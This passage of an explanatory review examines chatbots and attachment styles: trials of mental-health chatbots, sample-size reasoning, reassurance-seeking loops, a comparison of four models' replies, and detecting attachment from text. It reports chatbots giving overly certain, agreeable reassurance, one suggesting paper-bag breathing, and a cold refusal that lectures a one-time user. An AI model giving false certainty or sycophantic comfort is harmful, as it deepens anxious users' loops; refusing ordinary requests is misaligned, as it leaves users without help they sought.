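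Kai did adapt to each student in other ways. It used an initial assessment of their emotional state, difficulties and preferences to draw up a plan, then adjusted its replies and exercises as it gathered more information. For example, a student who slept badly might get relaxation exercises, while one who couldn't concentrate might get attention training. Insecure students may have benefited more because this personalization suited them, but the trial couldn't test that because it had no version of Kai without personalization. A developer can offer this kind of personalization without estimating anyone's attachment style, because it responds to problems that students report.

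### Useful engagement or growing reliance

Insecure and lonely students may have benefited more because they used Kai more. To explore this, Shoshani and colleagues combined loneliness, low social support, attachment anxiety and avoidance into a single "relational vulnerability" score. Among Kai users, students with higher scores sent more messages (0.41), and students who sent more messages had a larger fall in anxiety symptoms (−0.44). Multiplying the two gives about −0.18, which is most of the total link of −0.22 between vulnerability and the change in symptoms, and the remaining direct link was close to zero.

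The simplest interpretation is that people who use Kai more benefit more. Lonely students had fewer people to turn to, so they wrote to Kai more often and got more practice with its techniques. The least lonely students spent about 61 minutes a week with it, and the loneliest about 124. Three months after the program ended, the advantage over the waitlist in anxiety symptoms was still about 2 points, so it didn't depend on the final week's conversations.

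The same numbers could mean that students were coming to rely on Kai. Three quarters of users wanted to continue after the trial. According to Dolan, Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. They may no longer have needed it, or using an undemanding chatbot may have made it harder for them to face a therapist. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower wellbeing. Those companions are a different kind of product from Kai, and people with lower wellbeing may be more likely to seek support in the first place.

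Shoshani and colleagues can't answer this question because they did not measure emotional dependence or report whether students became more or less lonely. A student could worry less and still see fewer friends. They designed Kai to guard against this with exercises that drew students' attention to the people in their lives, but did not test whether those exercises worked.

It's also unclear whether messaging caused the improvement. Students chose how many messages to send, and those who found Kai helpful had more reason to keep writing, so improvement may also have increased messaging. The researchers ran this unplanned analysis after the trial and advise caution. Their combined score cannot show whether avoidant students wrote more than others. The survey of ChatGPT users described earlier found that neither attachment score predicted how many messages people sent, but those users were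 mostly doing homework, not looking for emotional support.

An experiment could separate the two interpretations by randomly limiting how often some students could use the program. If those students improved less, and friendships did not weaken in either group, that would favour the interpretation that the engagement was useful. Tracking use over time would also help, because someone who writes less as they recover is using the program differently from someone who writes more each week and feels distressed when it is unavailable.

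### Dropout and competing interests

The share of students still active on Kai fell from 83% in week 4 to 61% in week 12. Yet the paper reports scores for all 977 students at 12 weeks, and its statistics section describes no method for handling missing answers. Academic credit may have persuaded everyone to complete the questionnaires, but a complete response would be unusual. Three months later, only 629 students (64%) answered. The share was almost the same in all three groups, which is reassuring, although different kinds of students could have left each group.

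The researchers also had a stake in the result. Dolan identifies Shoshani as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the program. Dolan also describes a paper in *JAMA Network Open* by the same team that appears to report the same trial but counts 995 students instead of 977. The paper on attachment calls the trial pre-registered, but the registration is dated 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began. No student could have completed 12 weeks by then, so the researchers had not yet seen the main results.

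To reduce bias, an assistant with no connection to the company randomised the students, and the analysts didn't know which group each student was in. But the students knew, and they rated their own symptoms. Those who had just spent 12 weeks with an encouraging program may have been more inclined to report progress than those on the waitlist. An independent team would need to repeat the trial before anyone could rely on the modest differences between attachment styles.

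### Four weeks with engaging and neutral voices

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same chatbot, whereas the student trial compared Kai with other kinds of help or none. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. That makes nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

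The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect on any of them. The contrast between the engaging and neutral voices is the closest any of the three trials came to varying warmth, so this result is some evidence against warmth having a large average effect. But an engaging voice can be livelier without being kinder, and the average could hide opposite effects on anxious and avoidant users.

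In March 2025, the MIT and OpenAI team reported an exploratory finding that people with stronger attachment tendencies ended the trial lonelier. This finding addresses a different question from the student trial, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Everyone in the team's trial used a chatbot, so attachment may have predicted loneliness without changing the chatbot's effect. Someone who longs for closeness may become lonelier over four weeks whether or not they talk to ChatGPT.

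A finding about "attachment tendencies" in general also doesn't show whether anxious and avoidant users differ. The abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website omits the finding and instead reports that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, tended to show more emotional dependence and problematic use.

That abstract also reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whereas heavier users in the student trial did better. Neither team randomised how much people used the chatbot, so both patterns could reflect who became a heavy user. Heavy users of a program built around exercises may be the motivated students, while heavy users of a general chatbot may be people having a bad month.

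Other research also suggests that relief from anxiety does not always come with relief from loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the AI did no better than the journal. An earlier paper, *No person is an island*, proposed that employees who work more with AI feel lonelier and want more contact with others, especially if they are high in attachment anxiety. Four studies with 794 employees generally supported this. People usually use AI at work to get tasks done, so the loneliness may come from talking less to colleagues rather than from the AI's manner.

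### One conversation about a breakup

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a much shorter program on people whose distress was closely related to attachment. They recruited 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had gone through a breakup about 18 months earlier on average. They assigned 121 to a single conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called *overit* and 133 to questionnaires only.

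Besides consoling people, the chatbot asks about the breakup and identifies a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough". It then questions the evidence for that belief, suggests other explanations and helps the person put into words what has changed. Because a model told both to validate and to challenge usually just validates, Menzel and colleagues gave the model separate instructions for each phase and used a second call to the model to check whether the conversation had made progress.

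Seven days later, 171 people rated their distress again, on a scale from 16 to 64. Scores had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group. After about a month the gap had narrowed to 2.6 points, mainly because the control group had continued to recover.

Neither attachment anxiety (p = .165) nor avoidance (p = .664) significantly changed the effect. Some participants valued the chatbot's directness, while others found it uncomfortable. The paper does not report a test of whether attachment style explained this difference. A developer could ask people how direct they want the chatbot to be.

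Comparing the conversation with questionnaires alone doesn't show why it helped. Challenging a painful belief may have made the difference, or people may have felt better after telling anyone, or anything, what had happened. Menzel and colleagues suggest a comparison with a chatbot that offers only support. This would also inform tailoring, because it could show whether anxious people need comfort or do just as well when a chatbot questions their fears.

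### Why moderators need far larger samples

A trial can produce a non-significant p-value even if attachment style changes the benefit. Researchers estimate the average benefit by comparing two groups. To test whether attachment changes that benefit, they have to estimate it separately for people high and low in attachment anxiety, then subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses fewer people and so has more chance error, and the subtraction combines the errors.

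Suppose a trial divides N people equally between a program and a control group, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is approximately:

average benefit: 2σ / √N

difference in benefit between high and low scorers: 4σ / √N

The difference in benefit between people high and low in an attachment trait (one standard deviation above and below the average) has twice the standard error of the average benefit. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference as large as the average benefit takes four times as many people as detecting the average benefit itself. If the difference is half that size, as it roughly was for attachment anxiety in the student trial, it takes 16 times as many.

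Menzel and colleagues aimed to recruit 220 people, which they judged enough to detect the average effect after allowing for dropout. By the same reasoning, they would have needed about 880 people to detect a difference in benefit between attachment styles as large as that effect, and about 3,500 to detect a difference half as large.

The trial could reliably detect only differences of 7 points or more between high and low scorers, which is larger than the average benefit of 5.6. Based on the spread of scores among the 171 people who finished, the standard error is about 1.25 points for the average benefit, and therefore about 2.5 for the difference between high and low scorers. Trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 7 points here. If the chatbot had lowered distress by 8 points in anxious people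 and 3 in everyone else, the trial would probably have missed the difference.

A p-value of .165 corresponds to an estimate about 1.4 standard errors from zero, or roughly 3.5 points. Relative to the average benefit, that is slightly larger than the difference in the student trial. The paper doesn't give the direction, so the result is compatible with anxious people gaining less, the same or considerably more.

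Small samples can also produce large differences by chance. In unplanned analyses, Menzel and colleagues found that the chatbot helped men much more than women (p = .003). But only 21 men in the chatbot group completed the follow-up, and the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis. A similar result for attachment style in a sample this small would deserve the same caution.

A trial of tailored warmth would have to be larger still, because two versions of an assistant probably differ less from each other than an assistant differs from no help. If the effect of warm replies differed between high and low scorers by 0.2 standard deviations, about 3,100 people would have to complete the trial. Showing that warmth helps one group and harms the other would take even more people. If warmth improved the outcome by 0.1 standard deviations for people low in avoidance and worsened it by the same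 amount for people high in avoidance, detecting the harm would take about 6,300 people. Kirk and colleagues' steering-vector trial, with about 2,000 people, could have detected a difference of roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation if it had measured attachment style.

### Different outcomes, products and lengths

The three trials appear to disagree, but they measured different things.

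| Trial | Product and length | Comparison | Outcome | Role of attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoshani and colleagues | Exercises and open conversation, 12 weeks | Group therapy and a waitlist | Anxiety symptoms | Larger benefit at high attachment anxiety and, less certainly, at high avoidance |
| Fang and colleagues | General chatbot, four weeks | Other versions of the same chatbot | Loneliness | Stronger attachment tendencies went with more loneliness |
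| Menzel and colleagues | One structured conversation of about 20 minutes | Questionnaires only | Distress about a breakup | No significant difference |

The first two results could differ because the studies measured different outcomes. An anxiously attached student might learn to stop a spiral of worry but still be lonely. Shoshani and colleagues would record an improvement, while Fang and colleagues would record the loneliness.

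The products also differed in how much they structured the conversation. Kai and *overit* both steered users towards a task, such as reviewing the day or questioning a belief. A general chatbot mostly follows the user's lead, so an anxious user can spend the whole conversation asking whether a partner still cares. Structure may therefore matter more than warmth for anxious users, but none of the trials compared a structured assistant with an equally warm, unstructured one.

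The breakup trial might have had a null result even with a more precise test, because it was a single session of fixed length. Insecure students may have benefited more from Kai because they went back to it more often. If so, participants in the breakup trial should have benefited about equally, since they couldn't go back. They also had no chance to become dependent. Both the extra benefit and the extra risk for anxious users may come from how they use an assistant when they can return whenever they like.

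## Reassurance-seeking and avoidance loops with chatbots

A chatbot will answer the same question as many times as someone asks it. This helps people who have forgotten the answer, but it may harm those who remember it and keep asking for reassurance.

Suppose a woman's boyfriend usually texts at lunchtime, but today he hasn't. She takes the silence as a sign that he is losing interest and grows anxious. She asks a chatbot, which replies that he is probably busy, and she feels better. But she has learned nothing new about him, so her anxiety returns within an hour, when she remembers that he was quiet last night too. She asks again, adding this detail.

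Therapists have long studied reassurance-seeking loops in people who turn to their families and doctors. The evidence on chatbots is newer and more limited. It consists mainly of forum posts, single cases and tests of chatbots' replies, none of which included a measure of a real user's attachment style.

### Why relief strengthens the urge to ask

Psychologists explain the reassurance-seeking loop by negative reinforcement, in which people repeat whatever makes an unpleasant feeling stop. When a user asks a chatbot for reassurance and feels relief within seconds, she will be more inclined to ask the next time she feels uneasy.

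Asking also prevents her from learning that what she fears may not happen. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) describe how this learning works in exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have distressing thoughts that keep returning, and they repeat certain acts to relieve the distress. In treatment, they face what they fear without doing the things that would calm them. They form a new memory that the situation turned out to be safe, which competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. They learn from the gap between what they expected and what happened, and they have to stay uncertain long enough to notice it.

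Suppose the woman's anxiety reaches 8 out of 10, then falls to 3 within a minute if she asks the chatbot, or after an hour if she doesn't. She calms down either way, but only waiting shows her that the fear fades without an answer. If she asks, she can credit the chatbot with her recovery, which gives her a reason to consult it again. Wang (2026) adds in a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, that reassurance tends to lose its effect, so people need more of it for the same relief.

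Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person's surroundings impose. Answers reduce this friction when they come quickly, settle the doubt completely, fit the particular fear, take little effort to get and never run out. A chatbot user can reword the question until the answer matches the doubt exactly. Zaboski and colleagues note that a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

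They also point out that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. They argue by analogy with families. When relatives answer the repeated questions of someone with OCD, the symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well.

### Doubts about facts and doubts about being loved

A person with OCD may repeatedly ask whether the stove is off, and a person with health anxiety may ask whether a headache means a tumour. These questions have answers, which the person has often already heard. A person with attachment anxiety may instead ask whether their partner still loves them. No answer settles this for good, because feelings can change and every new message from the partner can look like evidence.

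The two kinds of doubt overlap in practice. Jordan Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD and anxiety, describes a partner who keeps asking "Do you still love me?" and scrutinises every answer. An assistant can't tell from the question alone whether it comes from someone with OCD, someone high in attachment anxiety or someone whose partner really is leaving.

The kind of doubt affects what a chatbot can honestly offer. A chatbot can explain how a disease usually begins, which may be all a worried person needs. But it doesn't know how a user's boyfriend feels, and it has heard only her side of the relationship. Its assurance that he loves her can comfort her, but unlike his own, it isn't evidence of his feelings.

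Excessive reassurance-seeking means persistently asking others to confirm that you are lovable and worthy, even after they have done so. In *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust* (Evraire, Dozois and Wilde, 2022), 110 couples who lived together reported on their reassurance-seeking over two weeks. People higher in attachment anxiety sought more reassurance and people higher in avoidance sought less, even after the researchers controlled for symptoms of depression. Several earlier studies, including one by Shaver and colleagues in 2005, had also linked reassurance-seeking to attachment anxiety.

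Controlling for depression matters because reassurance-seeking is also correlated with depression. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) pooled 38 studies with 6,973 people and found a correlation of .32 between the two. Across 16 studies, the correlation between reassurance-seeking and rejection by others was only .14. Neither figure measures how strongly attachment anxiety predicts reassurance-seeking, but the second is relevant to how the loop does harm.

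How people feel after seeking reassurance may also depend on attachment. According to Evraire and colleagues, Shaver's team found that women high in attachment anxiety reported more negative mood the day after seeking reassurance, while other women reported more positive mood. But nobody randomised who sought reassurance, so seeking it may not have caused these changes. An anxious woman may have asked more on days when her boyfriend really was distant, and his distance could also have lowered her mood the next day.

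In the 2022 study of couples, anxious women and avoidant men both trusted their partners less the day after seeking reassurance, so the couples don't fit a simple contrast between the styles either.

### A listener who never tires

Early researchers on reassurance-seeking and depression attributed much of the problem to how other people react. James Coyne proposed in 1976 that friends and partners reassure someone at first, become frustrated by the repeated requests and eventually reject the person. If that were the whole problem, a chatbot would be safer than a partner because it doesn't get frustrated. The learning account implies that a chatbot is riskier, because a partner's impatience at least makes the person stop asking.

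In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Ashleigh Golden and Elias Aboujaoude apply the learning account to AI and propose a model of how general-purpose chatbots can perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders. The model covers processes that several disorders share. As Wang summarises it, chatbots can reinforce reassurance-seeking, avoidance, a compulsive need to know and difficulty tolerating uncertainty.

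Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* that people get embarrassed when they question a partner over and over, but not when they question a chatbot. The chatbot's replies also sound authoritative and tend to agree with the user. Aboujaoude argues that after such immediate relief, only an equally immediate answer will calm people the next time. One perfectionist patient used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and now spends 10 to 12 with a chatbot.

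Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots cause anxiety in some people who had none before. These are clinical impressions, and an OCD clinic sees the people whose chatbot use has gone badly, not those who asked once and felt better.

Forum posts have a similar bias but show more of what people do. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts that mentioned AI in a Reddit community for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions, the acts that relieve their distress. They asked it for reassurance, confessed things to it or had it make decisions for them. Many knew this was a compulsion and asked the community how to stop. One person said Google had also reassured them but, unlike ChatGPT, couldn't address the specifics of their worry.

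Some had moved their questions from people to AI. One person now sent ChatGPT the thoughts they used to bother friends with, and wrote that their friends probably thought they were getting better. Another said that without ChatGPT they would be asking their parents all the time. This spares the friends and parents, but it also keeps them from seeing that something is wrong.

Not everyone reported harm. One person said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. Another said that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions. Barkhuff found the posts by searching for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and was the only person who coded them, so the counts don't show how common these experiences are among people with OCD, let alone among anxious users in general.

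The case closest to attachment anxiety comes from a psychiatric clinic in Canada. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She began using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024, and over the next two years came to use it for relationships as well. She uploaded a new partner's messages and asked whether he was losing interest, and had ChatGPT draft replies that would seem "natural, not too eager". After a breakup, she asked whether she and her ex would get back together.

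She felt more confident in the moment but less confident in her own judgement over time. Eventually she used ChatGPT even when she knew it wasn't helping. Asking it to predict the outcome of her graduate school applications made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop.

Hailey knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. Some replies then opened with a warning that they would be hard to read, which made them more believable, but she kept asking, "Are you just saying that?" She now doubted the chatbot as well as her partner. A developer who makes an assistant blunter with anxious users might therefore make its reassurance more convincing without reducing their need for it.

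Hailey's use also depended heavily on what was happening in her life. During a breakup or while applying to graduate schools, she turned to ChatGPT several times a day, but in calmer periods she could go days without it. A fixed label such as "anxious" wouldn't reflect that difference. The case can't show that ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence, since Armstrong used no standardised measures, and Hailey had doubted herself and sought reassurance from others long before she used AI.

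### How four models answered 360 worried posts

In the Leiden thesis, Wang measured how often chatbots give replies that could feed a loop, which Hailey's account doesn't show. Wang collected about 1,900 Reddit posts and had GPT-5.4 pick out those that sought reassurance. Three people labelled 100 of the same posts and agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as they agreed with each other. Wang then gave four models 360 of the posts, split equally among threats to health or safety, decisions, and relationships or self-worth. Each model replied once to each post, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply showed any of eight behaviours.

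| Behaviour (% of replies) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely to feed the loop** | | | | |
| Gives an overly certain answer | 82 | 68 | 98 | 96 |
| Tells the user what to conclude or do | 78 | 61 | 99 | 93 |
| Invites further analysis | 91 | 69 | 3 | 1 |
| Treats the feared belief as justified | 23 | 35 | 46 | 32 |
| **Likely to interrupt it** | | | | |
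| Admits what it can't know | 53 | 38 | 17 | 24 |
| Helps the user reason | 51 | 46 | 26 | 34 |
| Names the reassurance-seeking pattern | 20 | 38 | 19 | 23 |
| Steers towards coping | 51 | 29 | 56 | 52 |

All four models gave overly certain answers in most replies, and each named the pattern in fewer than four in ten. Qwen and Gemma usually settled the question and stopped, while GPT-5.4 and Claude were more careful about certainty but usually kept the conversation open. GPT-5.4 told one user who feared ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that reassurance helps only briefly, but then offered to go through the frightening symptoms with them, which could start the loop again.

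One reply can both interrupt a loop and reinforce it. Another user had waited from 7:30 until midnight for a partner, who had stopped at the home of his ex-girlfriend's mother, and asked whether it was wrong to feel upset. Gemma's reply advised against asking the partner that question, but it also said, "Trust your gut. If something feels wrong, it usually is." This is worse advice than empty comfort for someone high in attachment anxiety, who gets many false alarms from their gut.

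Some of what the judge counted as harmful is reasonable. GPT-5.4 correctly assured the user who feared ALS that worrying about the disease can't cause it, but the judge marked this as excessive certainty. The judge also treated "What you are feeling is completely valid" as part of endorsing a harmful belief, although those words only validate a feeling. The figures of 68% to 98% therefore don't measure the rate of false or unfounded claims, and the test can't show that warm wording reinforces the loop.

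The judge was also one of the models under test, so it may have scored replies in its own style too generously. People checked how it selected posts, but Wang doesn't report any check of how it scored replies. Because each model replied only once, the test couldn't show whether anyone would have come back to ask again.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with five kinds of vulnerability and six aims. The model held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. One vulnerability was "insecure attachment", which they described as fear of abandonment, sensitivity to rejection and reassurance-seeking. This is attachment anxiety, and the study did not include a user with avoidant attachment.

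A second model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. Of the six aims given to simulated users, seeking reassurance led to the least concerning replies, while seeking emotional dependence on the chatbot led to some of the most concerning. The reassurance result seems to contradict Wang's, but the two tests used different standards. Wang counted a soothing answer as a problem in itself, whereas here it was rated on the same scale as replies that encourage a manic person's risky plan, and it looks harmless by comparison.

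Replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, though more slowly for simulated users with OCD or insecure attachment than for those with mania or psychosis. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, later replies also improved, and the difference was still detectable after five turns. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. But the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the test doesn't show how often failures occur with real people. Clinicians' ratings correlated only moderately with the model's (.49), although the clinicians agreed with one another even less (.41).

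### From reassuring to interrupting

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) documents three years of these loops in Pan's own use of ChatGPT while living with panic disorder, which causes sudden attacks of intense fear. He identified 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms and had used ChatGPT in 31 of them. Nobody has yet tracked a large group of real users through such loops.

In one episode, he felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and feared he would die. ChatGPT's first reply mainly reassured him that the number alone did not indicate an emergency. When he measured again and reported a reading near 160, ChatGPT advised him not to keep measuring just to see the number fall. Half an hour later, he wrote that it was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT noted the word "finally", pointed out that he had needed a normal number before he could calm down, and asked him to stop measuring.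 He mentioned only then that he had taken more than 30 readings. ChatGPT again told him to stop, and to follow his doctor's advice on when to measure.

The pattern became visible because he kept reporting new readings. A test like Wang's would have scored the first reply and missed the rest.

Pan coded 792 of ChatGPT's replies. Of the 636 with one clear purpose, 114 mainly reassured him and 97 mainly tried to interrupt his checking, so interruption was fairly common. But Pan and colleagues stress that these labels describe only what ChatGPT proposed. Their records don't show whether he stopped measuring after the blood-pressure conversation.

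Another conversation shows how a rule for stopping can become something else to check. ChatGPT told Pan that he could stop monitoring his heart rate and blood pressure if they stayed within certain ranges for 48 to 72 hours. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him more criteria.

He is one person, a technology researcher with regular psychiatric care, and he did all the coding himself. ChatGPT also changed during those years. Still, his records show that a general-purpose chatbot can sometimes recognise a loop without being told about the user's personality.

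### When the chatbot replaces a person

An avoidant person can get into a different loop, which begins with the discomfort of turning to someone for support. Suppose a man gets a worrying medical test result. Telling his wife would mean letting her look after him, which he dislikes. He talks to a chatbot instead, and the discomfort passes. But he doesn't find out how she would have responded, so telling her will be no easier next time, and he may turn to the chatbot again.

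As in the anxious loop, relief rewards the behaviour and keeps the person from learning that they could have managed without it. Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, describe someone who consults an AI whenever they dread a social occasion. The AI replies with understanding and breathing exercises, and the person feels calmer but is no better prepared for the occasion. Anish and colleagues argue that repeated comfort of this kind can strengthen avoidance. Their article is an opinion piece with no new data, and they expect the effect mainly in people who use such tools often and get little prompting to reflect.

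Some indirect evidence supports the avoidant loop. Karr describes a 2025 study in which people tended to ask others for reassurance when they wanted emotional support, but to look for it online when they felt ashamed or feared judgement. Lin and Hou's interviews with avoidant students suggest a similar pattern.

This loop would be hard for an assistant to detect. The man might ask one practical question about his test result and leave, and nothing in the chat would show that he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

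When an avoidant man takes his worries to a chatbot instead of his wife, she may also lose a sign that he needs her. In Evraire and colleagues' study, women with avoidant partners trusted them more the day after the men sought reassurance. Earlier research cited in the study suggests that a request for reassurance can make up for some of the closeness that people with avoidant partners miss. But avoidant men trusted their partners less after seeking reassurance, so urging them all to confide more could lower their trust.

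People can turn to others less often without avoiding them. In the later years of his study, Pan called friends and family much less during attacks. One of them admitted to becoming anxious because of his attacks and sometimes sleeping badly for days afterwards. Pan says he had become better able to cope while staying close to them. His counsellor worried that relying on AI instead of counselling could lead him to withdraw from people. The drop in calls alone would fit either interpretation. But he still spoke to friends, his counsellor and his doctor when he felt worse, which is reassuring because someone in an avoidant loop would be least likely to do so then.

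### Three replies to one message

The woman from the start of this section might write, "It's been five hours and he still hasn't texted back. He's losing interest, isn't he?" The replies below are invented.

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Feeds the loop | "Not at all! Five hours is nothing, and he clearly adores you. Paste in his last few messages and I'll show you why." |
| Refuses coldly | "I can't answer that. You are seeking reassurance, and answering would reinforce the behaviour." |
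| Is warm but withholds certainty | "Five hours is a long time to keep looking at your phone, and I can see why you're uneasy. I can't tell from here what he's feeling. You'll know more when the two of you talk. What had you planned for this evening?" |

The first reply is the most pleasant to read, but in it the assistant claims to know how the boyfriend feels, and its offer to analyse his messages gives her something new to check. If he then texts that they need to talk, she will also have reason to distrust the next reassurance.

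The cold refusal avoids a false claim, and its account of reassurance may be correct. But she has asked only once, on a bad afternoon, and the reply treats her question as a symptom. It also leaves her alone with the worry and gives her nothing to do about it.

In the third reply, the assistant first validates her feeling without agreeing that he is losing interest. It then admits what it can't know, and doesn't soften this by guessing that he is busy, since she could take that as the answer she wanted. It ends with a question that directs her towards her evening, because asking about his tone last night would have kept her analysing him.

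If she asks again 20 minutes later, the assistant could say kindly that this is the same question and that it still doesn't know. It shouldn't look for new arguments, but it could suggest a short wait before she asks again. Karr has clients set a five-minute timer when they feel the urge to seek reassurance, and lengthen the delay as they practise. The wait gives her a chance to notice the worry ease by itself.

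An avoidant user might write instead, "He hasn't replied. Fine. Help me write a text to end it." A quick, polished draft could reinforce the avoidance loop by letting the user escape the discomfort of asking what happened. An assistant can help with the text and still ask, once, whether they have talked to him. This reply is just as warm as the one to the anxious woman, though the two users are trying to escape different things.

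Staying warm while withholding certainty may be hard for a model, since training for warmth made models more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. No study covered here has compared these kinds of reply among anxious and avoidant people to see who comes back to ask again.

### When plain reassurance is right

Most requests for reassurance are not part of a loop. Karr notes that everyone needs reassurance at times, and that it can ease distress, bring people closer and help them move on. A user who asks for the first time whether a common medicine is safe with coffee should get a plain answer, no matter how anxious they sound.

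One useful test of an answer is whether it gives the person something they didn't already have. In another of Pan's episodes, his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides. He was calmer when similar sensations came back later, and he doesn't recall the symptom troubling him after autumn 2025. The explanation worked where repeated readings had not, because he could use it again without asking. In the same conversation, ChatGPT mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which Pan and colleagues call unsafe, so an answer that ends a loop can still contain bad advice.

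Another reason not to withhold answers automatically is that a person who checks their pulse compulsively can still have a heart attack. In the blood-pressure conversation, ChatGPT told Pan to stop measuring but to seek urgent care if warning symptoms were new, persistent or getting worse. His psychiatrist cautioned that this kind of support could be risky for people with underlying heart disease.

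Refusing reassurance can also do harm, and may do the most harm to the people most likely to be in a loop. Someone who fears rejection can take a refusal as another rejection, much as insecure people in Collins and Feeney's experiment reacted badly to ambiguous notes. In one of Wang's examples, a user leaving a ten-year relationship asked Claude to confirm that it wasn't a mistake. Claude declined, and added that the need for validation might be part of what the user had to work on. Wang's judge scored the reply highly for naming the pattern. A therapist might say the same thing in the tenth session, after earning the client's trust, but this user had sent only one message.

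A refusal could harm avoidant users in a different way. They seldom ask for comfort, so a single request may have taken a lot of effort, and a lecture about reassurance-seeking would confirm their view that asking is pointless.

Zaboski and colleagues agree that an environment that never answers isn't ideal, and that deciding how much friction a person needs takes clinical judgement. An assistant lacks most of what a clinician would use to make that judgement, but it can often see whether the user has asked the same question before. It could answer plainly the first time and respond differently the fifth time, whatever the user's attachment style.

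## Inferring attachment style: accuracy, ethics and law

An assistant can detect a repeated question in the chat, but to adjust to a person's attachment style without asking, it would have to guess that style from the way they write. This is inferred tailoring, and it can only help if the guess is usually right. Even then, it may be unethical for a company to make the guess, or the law may restrict it.

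### What a correlation of .31 can identify

The strongest language marker that Wang and colleagues found was the share of emotional words in people's ChatGPT messages, which correlated with attachment anxiety at .31. Suppose a developer turned this marker into a detector. Among 1,000 users, the system flags the 200 who use the most emotional words, hoping to find the 200 who are highest in attachment anxiety. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the expected result is:

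| | Among the 200 most anxious | Not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 67 | 133 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 133 | 667 | 800 |

About 34% of the flagged users are anxious, compared with 20% if the system picked users at random. The system also misses two thirds of the anxious users. A stricter cutoff doesn't help much. If the system flags only the 50 heaviest users of emotional words, about 21 of them (42%) are anxious, but it misses 179 of the 200 anxious users.

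A real detector would probably do worse. The .31 correlation was the highest among about 80 language features, and the highest of many estimates tends to shrink when someone repeats the study. With 105 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .13 to .47, which would make between 25% and 42% of the flags correct. Each person's score was also an average over at least three months of chats, and a new user supplies far less text. Combining several markers might help a little, but they probably overlap, since people who use more emotional words probably also write "I" more often.

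The developer would have no reliable marker of avoidance. The strongest candidate, the use of words such as "they" and "them", had a correlation of .21 with avoidance, which was not significant after correction for testing many features. A low score on the anxiety marker would not identify avoidant users either, because people low in anxiety may be secure or avoidant. The system could therefore identify some anxious users, though poorly, but would have no basis for deciding who might want a cooler assistant.

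### Whether language models do better

Word counts ignore context, so "I hate waiting for him" and "I hate spreadsheets" score alike. A language model can tell them apart, and researchers have begun to test whether that makes guesses about attachment style more accurate.

The closest test is *The Language of Attachment* (Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana, 2025), which used transcripts of 78 psychotherapy sessions, each with a different patient. Experts had already classed the patients as secure, avoidant or preoccupied (roughly, high in attachment anxiety) by coding every sentence, which takes about 90 minutes a session. Experts who do this agree closely with each other, so the transcripts contain the information needed to classify patients. The researchers trained small language models on 66 sessions and tested them on passages from the other 12. Five versions of the best model averaged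 60% accuracy, and a majority vote among them reached 67%.

Those figures make the models look better than they are, because the models guessed "preoccupied" too often and that was also the most common class in the training data. When all three classes count equally, the majority vote classified 48% of passages correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. The percentages imply a test set of only 89 passages. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, was right 29% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

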